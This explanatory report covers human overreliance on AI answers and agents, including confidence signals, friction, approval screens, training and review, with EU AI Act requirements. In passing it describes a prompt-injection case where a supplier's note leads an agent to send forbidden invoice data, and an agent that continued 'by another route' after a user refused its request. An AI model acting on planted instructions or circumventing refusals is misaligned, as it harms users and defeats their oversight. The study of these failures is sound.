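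An assistant's wording is most dangerous when it expresses certainty about a wrong answer. If the company's assistant wrote "I am certain" before its 100 wrong answers and staff relied on 96% of them, the weekly loss would rise from $16,000 to $19,200.

Steyvers and colleagues studied whether a model's wording can convey the confidence shown by its probabilities. They first had people read ordinary explanations and estimate the chance that each answer was right. People's estimates separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of only about 60%, far below that of the models' probabilities. On multiple-choice questions, people generally overestimated the models' accuracy. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

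The researchers then wrote versions of each explanation that expressed low, medium or high confidence, and picked out the responses whose wording happened to match the model's probability. With these responses, people's estimates were better calibrated and better at distinguishing the model's right answers from its wrong ones. But their own answers to the multiple-choice questions were no more accurate. Most participants knew little about the subjects. When they overrode the model, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of those questions.

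### Confidence scores

A number is less vague than words, but users may not know how to use it. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, one group saw a bar showing how uncertain GPT-4o-mini was about its whole answer, based on the model's own estimate. These people were slightly less confident in their final answers than people who saw no uncertainty signal, but accepted wrong answers about as often.

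A third group saw an uncertainty score for each step of the argument. They accepted wrong answers about as often as people who saw no scores (both about 52%), but they checked less. They opened a link on about 32% of questions, compared with 56% for people without scores, and ran fewer web searches. Some apparently treated the scores as a substitute for checking. They targeted their searches better, searching on 34% of questions when the answer was wrong and 16% when it was right, but this did not make their final answers more accurate.

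The model's uncertainty scores may partly explain the weak results. The researchers did not select answers based on the quality of these scores, and they note that models often remain overconfident when they are wrong. A score with a high AUC might have worked better. The experiment shows the effect of adding a readily available score without first testing whether it tracks error.

### Highlighted passages

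Highlighting can show which part of a long answer to check. The simplest method colours words to which the model gave a low probability. *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 120 people who used an AI search tool to decide which of two cars had more cargo space for its length. Both highlighted versions of the tool marked a measurement in red if the model had given it a probability of 50% or less, and one also marked the other measurements in green.

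On the comparison that the model tended to get wrong, 26% of people chose the right car without highlighting, 53% with red highlighting alone, and 58% with red and green. The highlighting worked mainly by prompting people to search again. Among people who began by asking for the full comparison, 15 of 31 with highlighting asked a meaningful follow-up question on this task, compared with 2 of 19 without it. On an easier comparison, which the model usually got right, only 5 of 24 people with highlighting asked one.

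The researchers made conditions unusually favourable. They chose a comparison on which the model assigned low probabilities to its mistakes, so the experiment did not test what people do when a wrong number is marked green. They also gave the model the correct measurements for every search except the first one on that comparison. Searching again therefore usually produced the right figure, whereas an ordinary assistant might repeat its mistake.

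Word probabilities worked less well for code. In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023) gave 30 programmers up to ten minutes per task to correct faulty code from OpenAI's Codex. Each programmer did one task without highlights, one with low-probability words highlighted, and one with highlights on the words other programmers had most often changed.

| Highlighting | Average time | Tests passed | Highlighted words left unchanged |
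|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.3 minutes | 38% | – |
| Low-probability words | 9.6 minutes | 30% | 74% |
| Words likely to need editing | 8.6 minutes | 50% | 35% |

Highlighting likely edits made programmers significantly faster than highlighting low-probability words did, and the programmers concentrated their changes on the highlighted words. The differences in tests passed could be due to chance. Highlighting low-probability words was no better than leaving the code unhighlighted.

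The likely reason is that a low probability can mean either that the model may be wrong or that there are many good answers. A car has only one correct cargo volume, so a low probability suggests the number may be wrong. But a new function can have many good names, and the model may assign each a low probability even though none is a mistake. In one task, the low-probability highlight fell on a function's name, while the error was a "1" that should have been "-1".

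The same problem may explain why the table of signals shows opposite effects for highlighted words. On the reasoning questions, highlighting significantly reduced people's use of wrong advice, but it also seems to have reduced their use of right advice. On the medical questions, it raised overall agreement with the AI, perhaps because people took the many unmarked words as confirmation.

Predicting edits requires data about what users change. Vasconcelos and colleagues had nine other programmers correct the same pieces of code beforehand, so their highlights were almost an answer key. A company with a widely used coding tool could train a similar predictor on its records, but the predictor would be less accurate on new code. Even when the highlights are good, the unmarked parts can contain errors. On one task, a programmer could pass every test by changing only the highlighted words and still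 miss a special case. Three of the nine programmers who saw those highlights made this mistake. Programmers in the other groups made it about as often, but those with the highlights submitted the faulty code sooner.

### Training models to express doubt

Training a model on human preferences can reward it for sounding certain. In this kind of training, people compare two answers to the same question, and the developer adjusts the model to produce more answers like the ones people prefer. Suppose both answers give the same wrong drug dose, but only one says the dose may be wrong. A rater who can't check the dose may well choose the other answer because it is clearer, and choices like this train the model to sound confident whether or not it is right.

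Users' ratings suggest that this risk is real. In the hedging experiment, people who saw first-person hedges were less willing to use the system than people who saw none (2.9 versus 3.25 out of 5). In Bo and colleagues' experiment, highlighting uncertain words lowered people's ratings of how accurate and helpful the advice was. Companies competing for users are similarly tempted to leave out warnings. In *AI companies have stopped warning you that their chatbots aren’t doctors*, O'Donnell quotes MIT researcher Pat Pataranutaporn, who thinks that removing medical disclaimers makes people worry less about errors and so increases use.

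Preference training does not necessarily remove a model's information about its uncertainty, though. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) cites work by Tian and others showing that when models trained this way are asked how confident they are, their answers are often better calibrated than their word probabilities. A chatbot may therefore write a wrong answer in a confident tone but give it a fairly low confidence score if the user asks for one. A developer could make the model's wording reflect that score.

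Developers can also train a model to abstain, which means declining to answer when it is too unsure. The scoring has to make this worthwhile. If a right answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn nothing, guessing is always at least as good as abstaining. If a wrong answer costs one point, guessing pays only when the model is more than 50% likely to be right. If it costs nine points, the threshold is 90%:

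**p − 9 × (1 − p) > 0, so p > 0.9**

Here p is the chance that the answer is right. A developer could set a high penalty for wrong drug doses and a low one for bad film recommendations. But this would work only if the model acted on its confidence, and *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* points out that researchers have rarely tested whether models do so when the penalty for a mistake changes.

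Abstention has an advantage over a hedge because users can't accept an answer they never see, but they also lose right answers. In the example at the start of this section, if the company's assistant withheld the 150 answers it flagged, staff would avoid 60 wrong answers but lose 90 right ones. A partial refusal may be better, where the assistant gives what it has evidence for and says where no source data exist. Blanchard and colleagues list an explicit statement that no source data exist among the signals that have changed people's behaviour.

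Making a model less sycophantic can improve its output considerably, as in Naveed and Fain's tests, but there is less evidence about how users respond to the change. The best evidence comes from Batista and Griffiths' number puzzle, in which more people found the rule when the chatbot chose its examples at random.

The case for making an AI's manner less human-like is even weaker. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that expressions of empathy and follow-up questions influence how competent and trustworthy a model seems, which gives developers a reason to use them sparingly. But removing every human-like feature could increase overreliance. The first-person hedge ("I'm not sure") significantly lowered agreement with the AI, while the impersonal one did not. People also rated the system that used the first-person hedge as no more human-like than the one that never hedged.

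## Making users think before they accept an answer

A signal of doubt works only if the user acts on it, and many users don't. Friction, which researchers often call a cognitive forcing function, is a deliberate step, delay or question that makes people think before they accept an output. The idea comes from safety-critical work such as medicine and aviation. Many diagnostic errors come from faulty reasoning rather than a lack of knowledge, so a hospital may have doctors complete a checklist, take a "diagnostic time-out" or rule out an alternative before they settle on a diagnosis. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) cites studies suggesting that such steps improve diagnosis more than teaching doctors about their biases.

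A designer can have users give their own answer before they see the AI's, show the AI's answer only when users ask for it, or show it after a delay. The designer can also put a question beside the AI's answer, require users to give a reason for accepting it, or add an extra click before it takes effect. These steps demand very different amounts of thought. Users can make an extra click without reading anything, but if they have already given their own answer, they can compare it with the AI's.

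### Answering first, asking or waiting

Buçinca and colleagues ran the founding experiment on adding friction to AI advice. They showed 199 online workers pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient to remove in 75% of the pictures. In the ordinary versions, its suggestion and explanation appeared immediately. In the friction versions, people either answered before seeing the AI's suggestion and could then change their answer, clicked a button to see the suggestion, or waited 30 seconds for it.

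| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Suggestion with friction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient to remove, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found it when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Friction cut acceptance of wrong suggestions by a quarter, but on meals where the AI was wrong, people with friction still did much worse than people without AI. Friction made no significant difference to accuracy over all the meals. Since a quarter of the suggestions were wrong, the averages imply that when the AI was right, people found the right ingredient about 72% of the time without friction and 67% with it. Friction therefore seems to have made people reject some good advice. If they behaved the same way with an AI that was right 90% of the time, friction would lower their overall accuracy from about 66% to 63%. This estimate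 is rough, and the difference on meals where the AI was right could be due to chance.

The three friction versions did not differ significantly. Other experiments suggest that making people ask for an answer does little to reduce overreliance, since chatbot users already have to ask. Shaw and Nave's participants had to open the chatbot, and they still followed most of its wrong answers. Having people answer first doesn't reliably prevent overreliance either. Bo and colleagues' participants answered before seeing the advice, but when they got no warning, they still accepted more than half of the wrong advice that contradicted their answers.

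The experiment's best-known finding is that when the AI was wrong, people did best with the versions they trusted least, least wanted to use and found most difficult. A company that chooses features by popularity may therefore drop the ones that work. The dislike was mild, though. When asked whether they would like to use the system often, people rated the friction versions 3.62 out of 5 and the ordinary ones 3.78, a difference that could be due to chance.

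Buçinca and colleagues also split participants by how much they enjoy effortful thinking. Friction lowered acceptance of wrong suggestions from 77% to 57% in the half who enjoy it more. In the other half it fell from 50% to 37%, which was not statistically significant. The researchers conclude that friction mostly helps people who already like to think. Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* describes a study of 1,000 students using ChatGPT that found a similar effect. But in Buçinca's study, both halves improved almost equally at finding the right ingredient when the AI was wrong (from 8% to 29% and from 9% to 26%). The benefits differed only when people also had to choose the best substitute, so the difference may depend on how hard the task is.

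Designers can also show only part of the AI's explanation, so that users have to work out the rest. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* reports two studies of this approach, one in which 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network and another in which 210 people corrected spelling and grammar. Partial explanations reduced overreliance on wrong suggestions.

Delays are riskier with chatbots, because users may take a pause as a sign of careful thought. Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, gave 240 people writing and advice tasks with GPT-4o, whose answers started after 2, 9 or 20 seconds. The delay did not change how people used the chatbot, but those who waited 2 seconds rated its answers less thoughtful and less useful than those who waited 9 or 20. Participants often thought the longer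 waits meant the AI was deliberating.

Tan and colleagues did not test whether people caught errors, but the contrast with the meal experiment makes sense. People waiting for advice about a meal could form an opinion in 30 seconds because they had a picture to study and a short list to choose from. Someone waiting for a chatbot to draft an email has less to work with, and may end up more impressed by the draft.

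### Friction in chatbots and writing tools

Adding friction to every exchange with a chatbot can remove the reason for using one. Chen and Gero (2026), in *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, had 24 people write short paragraphs alone, with an ordinary chatbot and with six altered versions of it:

- Users had to write a prompt of at least 20 words and got a reply about half as long.
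- Users had to draft their own response before the chatbot replied.
- Users could read the reply only while holding down four keys.
- The reply disappeared every 15 seconds until the user moved a slider.
- The chatbot wrote one sentence at a time.
- The chatbot only asked questions.

All six versions increased workload, writing time and people's sense that the text was their own. People took an average of 3.15 minutes to write a paragraph with the ordinary chatbot and more than twice as long with the 20-word minimum. On average, they took longer with each of the six versions than without AI.

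Of the chatbot versions, the one that only asked questions helped people remember their own text best. They scored an average of 0.78 out of 1 on recall with it, compared with 0.38 with the ordinary chatbot and 0.88 when writing alone. Some participants said the questions helped them think, but one who already knew what to argue wanted supporting facts and found more questions frustrating. Questions seem most useful before a user has formed a view.

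Drafting a response first had a weaker effect. Participants often wrote a real opinion, but their recall was not significantly better than with the ordinary chatbot. Chen and Gero suggest that people could still adopt the complete text that followed without reading it closely. Similarly, asking a lawyer for an opinion before the AI drafts a brief would do little to make the lawyer check the brief's citations.

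Users also found ways around the friction. One participant reached the 20-word minimum by typing strings of repeated letters, and another pasted the chatbot's earlier text back into the prompt. Others followed the rules but asked for shorter answers they could read before the text disappeared. Chen and Gero did not measure whether people accepted wrong answers, so their results concern effort and involvement, which may not lead to fewer mistakes.

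Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) planted errors in an experiment on prompting people to think critically about an AI's plan. They had 214 people review five plans that GPT-4o had made for writing tasks, such as summarising a news article, along with the draft based on each plan. Three plans contained an error, such as a missing step, that carried over into the draft. After people had given a first opinion, one group had to pick a step in the plan and identify what the AI had assumed in choosing it. Another group had to name the most critical step and consider what would happen if it changed or failed. A third group did both exercises, and a fourth just clicked "Proceed".

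People who looked for assumptions missed the fewest errors, and people who answered the what-if questions missed the most. The difference between these two groups was statistically significant, but neither group differed significantly from the people who just clicked, so the simple comparison doesn't show that either exercise was better than no exercise.

A further analysis, which adjusted for differences between people and tasks, found that looking for assumptions more than halved the odds of accurate feedback compared with just clicking (odds ratio 0.45), although unadjusted accuracy was highest in the group that looked for assumptions. It also found that people judged the faulty plans more accurately than the sound ones, while the unadjusted figures showed the opposite. Both reversals would make sense if the analysis had predicted inaccurate feedback instead of accurate feedback, and in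 that case the exercise helped. Because the result is unclear, a product team should test such a prompt on its own users before adopting it.

Interviews with 12 other people suggest how the exercise might help. One participant had skimmed a draft without knowing where to start checking. When asked about assumptions, the participant went back to a step in the plan and noticed that the AI had assumed access to information that was not in the source material. In the main experiment, people rated doing both exercises as more helpful than doing either alone, but doing both did not significantly reduce missed errors.

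Welzel and Vincent tried a gentler kind of friction, a writing tool that shows people, as they write, how closely their text resembles the AI's suggestion. In a trial with four students, the tool seemed to make them more aware of what they were reusing. It could prompt a writer to reread a borrowed passage, but it doesn't show whether the passage is true.

### Approving an agent's plans and actions

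Many agents have built-in friction because they ask for permission before they run a command, send a message or delete a file. The request comes at a good moment, just before an error does damage, but users can easily approve it without reading it.

The largest set of figures comes from *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic's announcement about its coding agent. Users approve 97% of the agent's requests to take an action. Most of those requests are probably safe, so the approval rate alone is not evidence of carelessness. But users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents. Plans come up less often and describe the whole job, so people may read them more carefully. A rejection does not always mean the user caught an error, since people may also reject a sound plan after changing their minds about what they want.

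Anthropic also tested whether people would refuse to approve a clearly dangerous command. It hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring, and partway through each session it replaced one approval request with such a command. Only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, which is what one would expect if people stop paying attention to a prompt they see all the time. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

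Anthropic was launching that automated check to replace manual approval, so it had an interest in the result. The testers were also working in a test environment, where they lost nothing if a file was destroyed. Developers may be more careful with their own code. Even so, the catch rate late in a session was 5%, and a rate several times higher would still be poor.

People without a software background did better in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). The 113 participants supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. People who approved each action separately let through about 40% of the excessive actions. When a model reviewed the actions instead, about 46% got through, so automated review is not always better than a person. Yan's test was harder in one respect,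 because an action can exceed a request without being obviously dangerous. Some participants may also have been happy with the extra actions.

A third group set rules in advance for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. This group let through the most overreach, about 60% of it. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions still came back to them one at a time, and participants approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead. The rules cut requests from 18 to about 11, but did not reliably save time once Yan included the time spent setting them.

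Code review shows a similar pattern over a longer period. In *Habituation at the Gate* (2026), people reviewing code written by AI agents approved more of it over time and wrote 28% fewer comments. The paper attributes this mainly to habituation, arguing that reviewers who had only learned to trust the agent would approve more code but inspect it just as closely. That argument is doubtful, because reviewers with good reason to expect fewer errors also have less reason to look for them. The paper acknowledges that part of the decline may be rational. Finding out whether these reviewers were missing more errors would require planting some in the code.

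*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that people may keep approving an agent's requests out of habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving, rather than because they trust it more. Refusing does not always stop the agent. One interviewee turned down several requests, but the agent carried on by another route, and the user was unsure whether it was still working within the limit.

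Anthropic found that 62% of Claude Code users had at some point turned permission checks off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of permission requests per session. These reports can't show how often automatic approval leads to harm, because they leave out the sessions that went well.

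Users can approve fewer actions by hand without supervising the agent less. According to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt the agent more often when something looks wrong. This may be a better use of their attention than reading every request, as long as the agent's mistakes are visible and reversible.

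### What an approval request should show

A careful user can still approve a harmful action if the agent's approval request leaves out what makes it harmful. In 31 of the 290 reports about files, the request showed a command without its effect on the user's files. For example, "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the script contains.

The harm may also depend on something the agent did earlier. In an example from *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), a user asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send the auditor only the summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice data into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The user has approved the recipient and the file name is ordinary, so nothing in the request shows that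 the file contains data the user said not to send.

Hossain and colleagues tested four approval screens with 80 volunteers, 20 per screen. Each person decided on 12 requests, half of them unsafe.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact action, file and recipient as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
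| The user's original instruction and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with a statement of the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

In the invoice example, the last screen showed that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor, but not whether this broke the user's instruction. Most of the improvement came from adding information. The further gain from stating the combined effect in this way was 7.9 percentage points after adjustment, which could be due to chance (95% interval from a loss of 3.8 to a gain of 19.7). The statement also made no difference when the violation depended on a chain of several steps, where people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with or without it.

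Half of the requests in this experiment were unsafe, a far higher share than real agents make. If 10 of 1,000 requests were unsafe and people behaved as they did here, replacing the short description with the fullest screen would stop about three more unsafe actions. But people would also refuse nearly 60 more safe ones and spend almost five more hours deciding. They would probably become less careful after hundreds of safe requests, which a test with 12 decisions cannot show. The fullest screen is therefore best kept for actions that could do serious damage.

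### Designing an interruption

A company first has to decide which answers to interrupt. If the company in the running example added a question to every answer, nine in ten interruptions would be for correct answers, and staff would soon learn to click through. If it interrupted only the answers that the assistant flags as doubtful, two in five interruptions would be for mistakes. Buçinca and colleagues likewise propose adding friction only where it is likely to improve the decision. The choice also depends on how much harm a mistake could do. A company could interrupt every answer about a tax filing, even those the assistant doesn't flag, and no answers about the canteen menu.

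For an agent, the same reasoning means sorting its possible actions before it starts. It can read files and edit drafts without asking if the user can undo the changes, and the software can block actions that nobody should approve, such as sending passwords outside the company. The user then has to approve only a short list of actions that are sometimes right and hard to reverse, such as paying an invoice. Yan's results suggest that somebody has to set rules that allow or block actions outright, because people left to choose for themselves mostly chose "ask".

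When to interrupt users depends on what they know. Someone who can form their own opinion quickly, such as a radiologist looking at a scan, should do so before the AI's answer appears. An employee who asks about an unfamiliar tax rule has no opinion to record, so the interruption should come later, when the employee is about to use the answer and can check the source. An agent should ask for approval of its plan before it starts, and again just before an irreversible step, because it may encounter misleading instructions while carrying out the plan, as in the invoice example.

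Nobody has established how many interruptions a person can handle in a day. Anthropic's testers caught few dangerous commands even early in a session, so fewer requests will not be enough by themselves. An organisation can find its own limit by occasionally planting a harmless request that staff should refuse, and reducing the number of real requests if too many people approve it. Very short decision times are also a warning, since someone who approves a 12-step log in two seconds has not read it.

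A check should be hard to complete without looking at the part that could be wrong. Users can answer "Are you sure?" without looking. Requiring a reason has the same problem if people can type "looks fine" or have a chatbot write it, although there is little direct evidence on required reasons. Before an AI agent pays an invoice, the accounts clerk could instead enter the amount from the original invoice, and the software could compare it with the payment. Before using an assistant's answer about a tax rate, an employee could pick the rate from the official table.

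Such a step also gives the user a way to find the right answer, which friction alone does not. Even without AI, people in the meal experiment found the right ingredient on only about half of the meals that the AI got wrong. On the other half, more thinking could not have helped them much unless they had a table of carbohydrates.

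## Training users and organising review

Friction gives people a moment to think, but they may still not know what to look for or not have time to look. Employers usually respond by training staff to use AI, having somebody review the output, or both.

### What training changes

Courses on AI literacy, meaning the knowledge and skills to use AI sensibly, usually explain how language models work, describe their typical failures and give advice on prompts and checking. Some also include practice. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot in which second-year medical students had a lecture on AI's limitations and then used a chatbot in a diagnostic exercise.

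Reading about the failures may do little by itself. Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, randomly gave Estonian school students either a brief introduction to ChatGPT or a longer text that also covered how it works, its limitations and how to use it properly. The 36 students in the final analysis then solved eight maths puzzles with advice from ChatGPT, which was wrong on four of them. Those who had read the longer text accepted 49% of the wrong answers, compared with 56% for the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They also rejected 37% of the right answers, while the others rejected 19%.

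If staff in the running example reacted the same way, they would accept 7 fewer of the week's 100 wrong answers but reject about 160 more of the 900 right ones. However, the experiment was too small to rule out a real benefit. The 95% confidence interval for the change in accepted errors runs from a fall of about 27 percentage points to a rise of about 13. The researchers also excluded five students who spent less than 30 seconds on the longer text, whereas an employer would have to include staff who skim.

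Practice seems more promising. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) studied a two-hour workshop at a French school. Pupils aged about 13 to 15 predicted whether a prompt would work, judged the answer and revised the prompt. Two days later, pupils solved six science problems with a chatbot. For half of the problems, the suggested prompt left out important information, so the answer was likely to be vague or incomplete. Pupils who had attended the workshop accepted 52% of these poor prompts, compared with 67% for those who had not. After accepting one, workshop pupils asked a follow-up question 59% of the time, compared with 28% for the others. They were also better at judging whether the answers were correct.

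The school assigned whole classes to the workshop according to the timetable, so the groups may have differed beforehand. The researchers also left out 27 workshop pupils who missed the test. A follow-up question works well when an answer is incomplete, but much less well when a chatbot defends a false claim, as in the experiment by Liu and colleagues, where the chatbot persuaded users who had raised doubts.

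Training users to counter AI sycophancy has had mixed results. In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026) had 60 people rank survival equipment alone and then with GPT-4o, both before and after training. Everyone watched a video warning about sycophancy. One group then learned general prompting techniques, while the other learned to keep personal assumptions out of prompts and to ask for criticism and evidence.

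When users had received the specialised training, the chatbot was much less likely to repeat their wrong items at the same place in the ranking (odds ratio 0.26). But it still carried over wrong items about as often, and the trained users' final rankings were no more accurate than the other group's. Both groups had seen the warning, so the experiment tested only the effect of adding the training.

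Professionals can still follow bad AI advice after a long course. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, physicians did so after 20 hours of training. The trial had no untrained group for comparison, so the course may have helped somewhat.

The later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave some of its trained physicians two extra cues. One was ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, and the other was a traffic light and a numerical rating for each case, based on ratings by three language models. Physicians with the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those without them (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Training can teach doctors that ChatGPT makes mistakes, and the traffic light also suggests which cases to recheck. The physicians saw both cues together,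 so the trial can't show which one helped.

An employer can't judge a course by asking people what they learned. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), adults who played the part of a language model in training rated their own AI literacy higher than a control group did (an average of 55.2 points against 51.4), but trust in AI fell in both groups. In the French school, neither pupils' views of AI nor their ratings of their own thinking habits reliably predicted how they used the chatbot. Testers should instead plant errors in AI answers before the course, after it and again some months later, and count how often people reject right answers as well as how often they accept wrong ones.

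The course should use mistakes the company's own assistant has made, mixed with correct answers in realistic proportions. An exercise containing only errors could teach staff to reject every answer. *To Err Is AI!* (2024), an experiment in which people practised finding an AI system's faults, warns that drawing attention to the system's weaknesses may lead to under-reliance.

### Feedback and responsibility

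People can't learn when to distrust a tool if they never find out which answers were wrong. Suppose the employee in the running example gets 20 answers a week, of which two are wrong on average. If she accepts 80% of the wrong answers, she notices a mistake about once every two and a half weeks. The assistant then seems to her to be wrong 2% of the time, when it is actually wrong 10% of the time. She will therefore skip checks that are well worth making, and she won't learn the true error rate from experience alone.

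Learning the outcome of each decision may not be enough either. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026), 105 physicians chose whether to give a new drug to each of 60 fictitious patients, and immediately saw whether the patient recovered. A non-generative AI system had labelled half of the patients highly sensitive to the drug and half less sensitive. The labels were meaningless, because in both groups 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it.

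The physicians treated 89% of the patients labelled highly sensitive and 56% of the others. At those rates, about 19 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients would recover, compared with about 14 of the other 30, so anyone who only counted recoveries would think the labels were right. To discover the mistake, a physician had to leave out the untreated patients and compare the treated patients in one group with those in the other. The physicians rated the drug's effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for the first group and 51 for the second, when the correct answer was 50 for both.

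The disease was invented and the physicians had no other information about the patients, so the experiment doesn't show how often this happens in a hospital. But the same problem exists wherever people's choices affect what they see. A manager who interviews only the applicants an AI recommends will never learn how good the others were. Useful feedback therefore has to include some cases where nobody followed the AI, and it should reach the person who made the decision while they still remember making it.

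People can become more careful when they have to answer for the result. *Accountability and Automation Bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) reports an experiment with a simulated flight task in which people who had to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions showed less automation bias. The payments in the experiments by Shaw and Nave and by Marcoccia and colleagues also made people more careful, though only slightly in the second.

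Responsibility can also make people reject good advice. In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* argues that people who are legally or ethically responsible for a decision feel they need to contribute, so they override systems that are more accurate than they are. If a reviewer at the company caught half of the 80 mistakes that staff accept each week but wrongly changed 5% of the 900 right answers, the review would remove 40 errors and add 45.

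Managers should hold people responsible for making the agreed check and recording what they found, and should count rejecting a correct answer as a mistake too. Punishing everyone who reports an accepted error would discourage the reports the company needs to find out where its assistant fails.

### Why a human reviewer may catch little

Johannes Walter, a researcher at the economic research centre ZEW, said in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* that "too many people perceive human oversight as a panacea." A reviewer needs time, something to check the AI's answer against, and a judgement that neither the AI nor a colleague has already influenced.

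If checking an answer takes ten minutes, checking 1,000 answers a week takes about 167 hours, or more than four full-time jobs. A single reviewer working 40 hours a week would have 2.4 minutes for each answer, which is enough to notice a spelling mistake but probably not an outdated tax rate.

Managers have little research to help them decide how much time to allow for checking AI output. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI* (2026) reviewed 21 studies covering 2,885 health professionals. Tools that write up consultations were associated with lower workload, mainly among people who had volunteered to try them early. Results for medical imaging and decision support were mixed, with some studies finding a higher workload. None of the studies used a validated instrument to measure the burden of checking, so an organisation will have to time its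 own checks.

A reviewer also needs the original material. The Boston Consulting Group experiment suggests that someone who sees only a finished memo may approve a wrong recommendation because it is well written. By contrast, *A large language model for complex cardiology care* reports a trial in which cardiologists usually identified the hallucinations of AMIE, a medical language model, and made fewer errors overall with its help. One cardiologist noticed that AMIE had mentioned a feature of a heart scan that the scan results did not explicitly state. The cardiologists reported hallucinations in 6.5% of AMIE's responses, but that figure excludes any they missed.

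Reviewers who see the AI's answer first may miss its mistakes. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 questions on which a model had low confidence, the kind an organisation would most want a person to review. The model got 76 of them wrong. Seeing the model's answers made people considerably more accurate when it was right but not meaningfully more accurate when it was wrong, and they adopted its wrong answers more often than not. This pattern did not appear when people worked on smaller parts of the question without seeing the model's answers.

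Reviewers should form their own view on at least the most important points before they read the AI's answer. They should also keep that view out of the prompt. In Koyuturk and colleagues' experiment, the chatbot recommended more wrong items to people whose own first ranking contained more of them.

A second reviewer catches fewer mistakes than one might expect. If two people each accept 80% of wrong answers independently, 64% get past both, and the company's weekly loss falls from $16,000 to $12,800. But a mistake plausible enough to fool one person will often fool the other, and someone who sees a colleague's approval has less reason to check the answer. In *Automation Bias and Errors* (2000), another simulated flight experiment, Skitka, Mosier and colleagues found that two-person crews were as likely as individuals to follow a wrong automated instruction that other information contradicted.

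Checking a random sample takes much less time but prevents few errors. A reviewer who checks 50 of the week's 1,000 answers will spend about eight hours and find around four of the 80 accepted mistakes. The sample is mainly useful for showing staff what they missed and giving the company an error rate. To prevent harm, the company should have someone check every answer on the few subjects where a mistake would be expensive, and use random samples for the rest.

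### What the rules require

Two provisions of the EU's AI Act bear directly on overreliance. Article 4, on AI literacy, has applied since February 2025 to providers, which develop AI systems, and deployers, which use them in their work. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* weakened it in July 2026. Organisations previously had to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. They now have to "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

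The Bundesnetzagentur's *AI literacy*, guidance from the German regulator, says the law requires no standard course, certificate or AI officer. It recommends recording the content, length and participants of any training, because a lack of AI literacy may count as a breach of a duty of care, especially if it leads to harm. It also recommends evaluating the training regularly. A company would need that evaluation to find out whether staff now accept fewer mistakes, because attendance records would only help to show that it had complied.

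Article 14 requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must supply these systems so that the people overseeing them can "remain aware" of automation bias. The 2026 amendments postponed this duty to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. Systems on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. An ordinary office AI assistant or a law firm's drafting tool will usually fall outside Article 14.

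Knowing that AI makes mistakes is a weak safeguard against accepting them. The physicians with 20 hours of training had presumably heard that ChatGPT makes mistakes. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law's focus on providers neglects how design and context cause the bias. A provider can explain automation bias in a manual, but the deployer decides how many cases a reviewer must check per hour. Article 26 requires deployers of high-risk systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them, but it sets no minimum time for a check.

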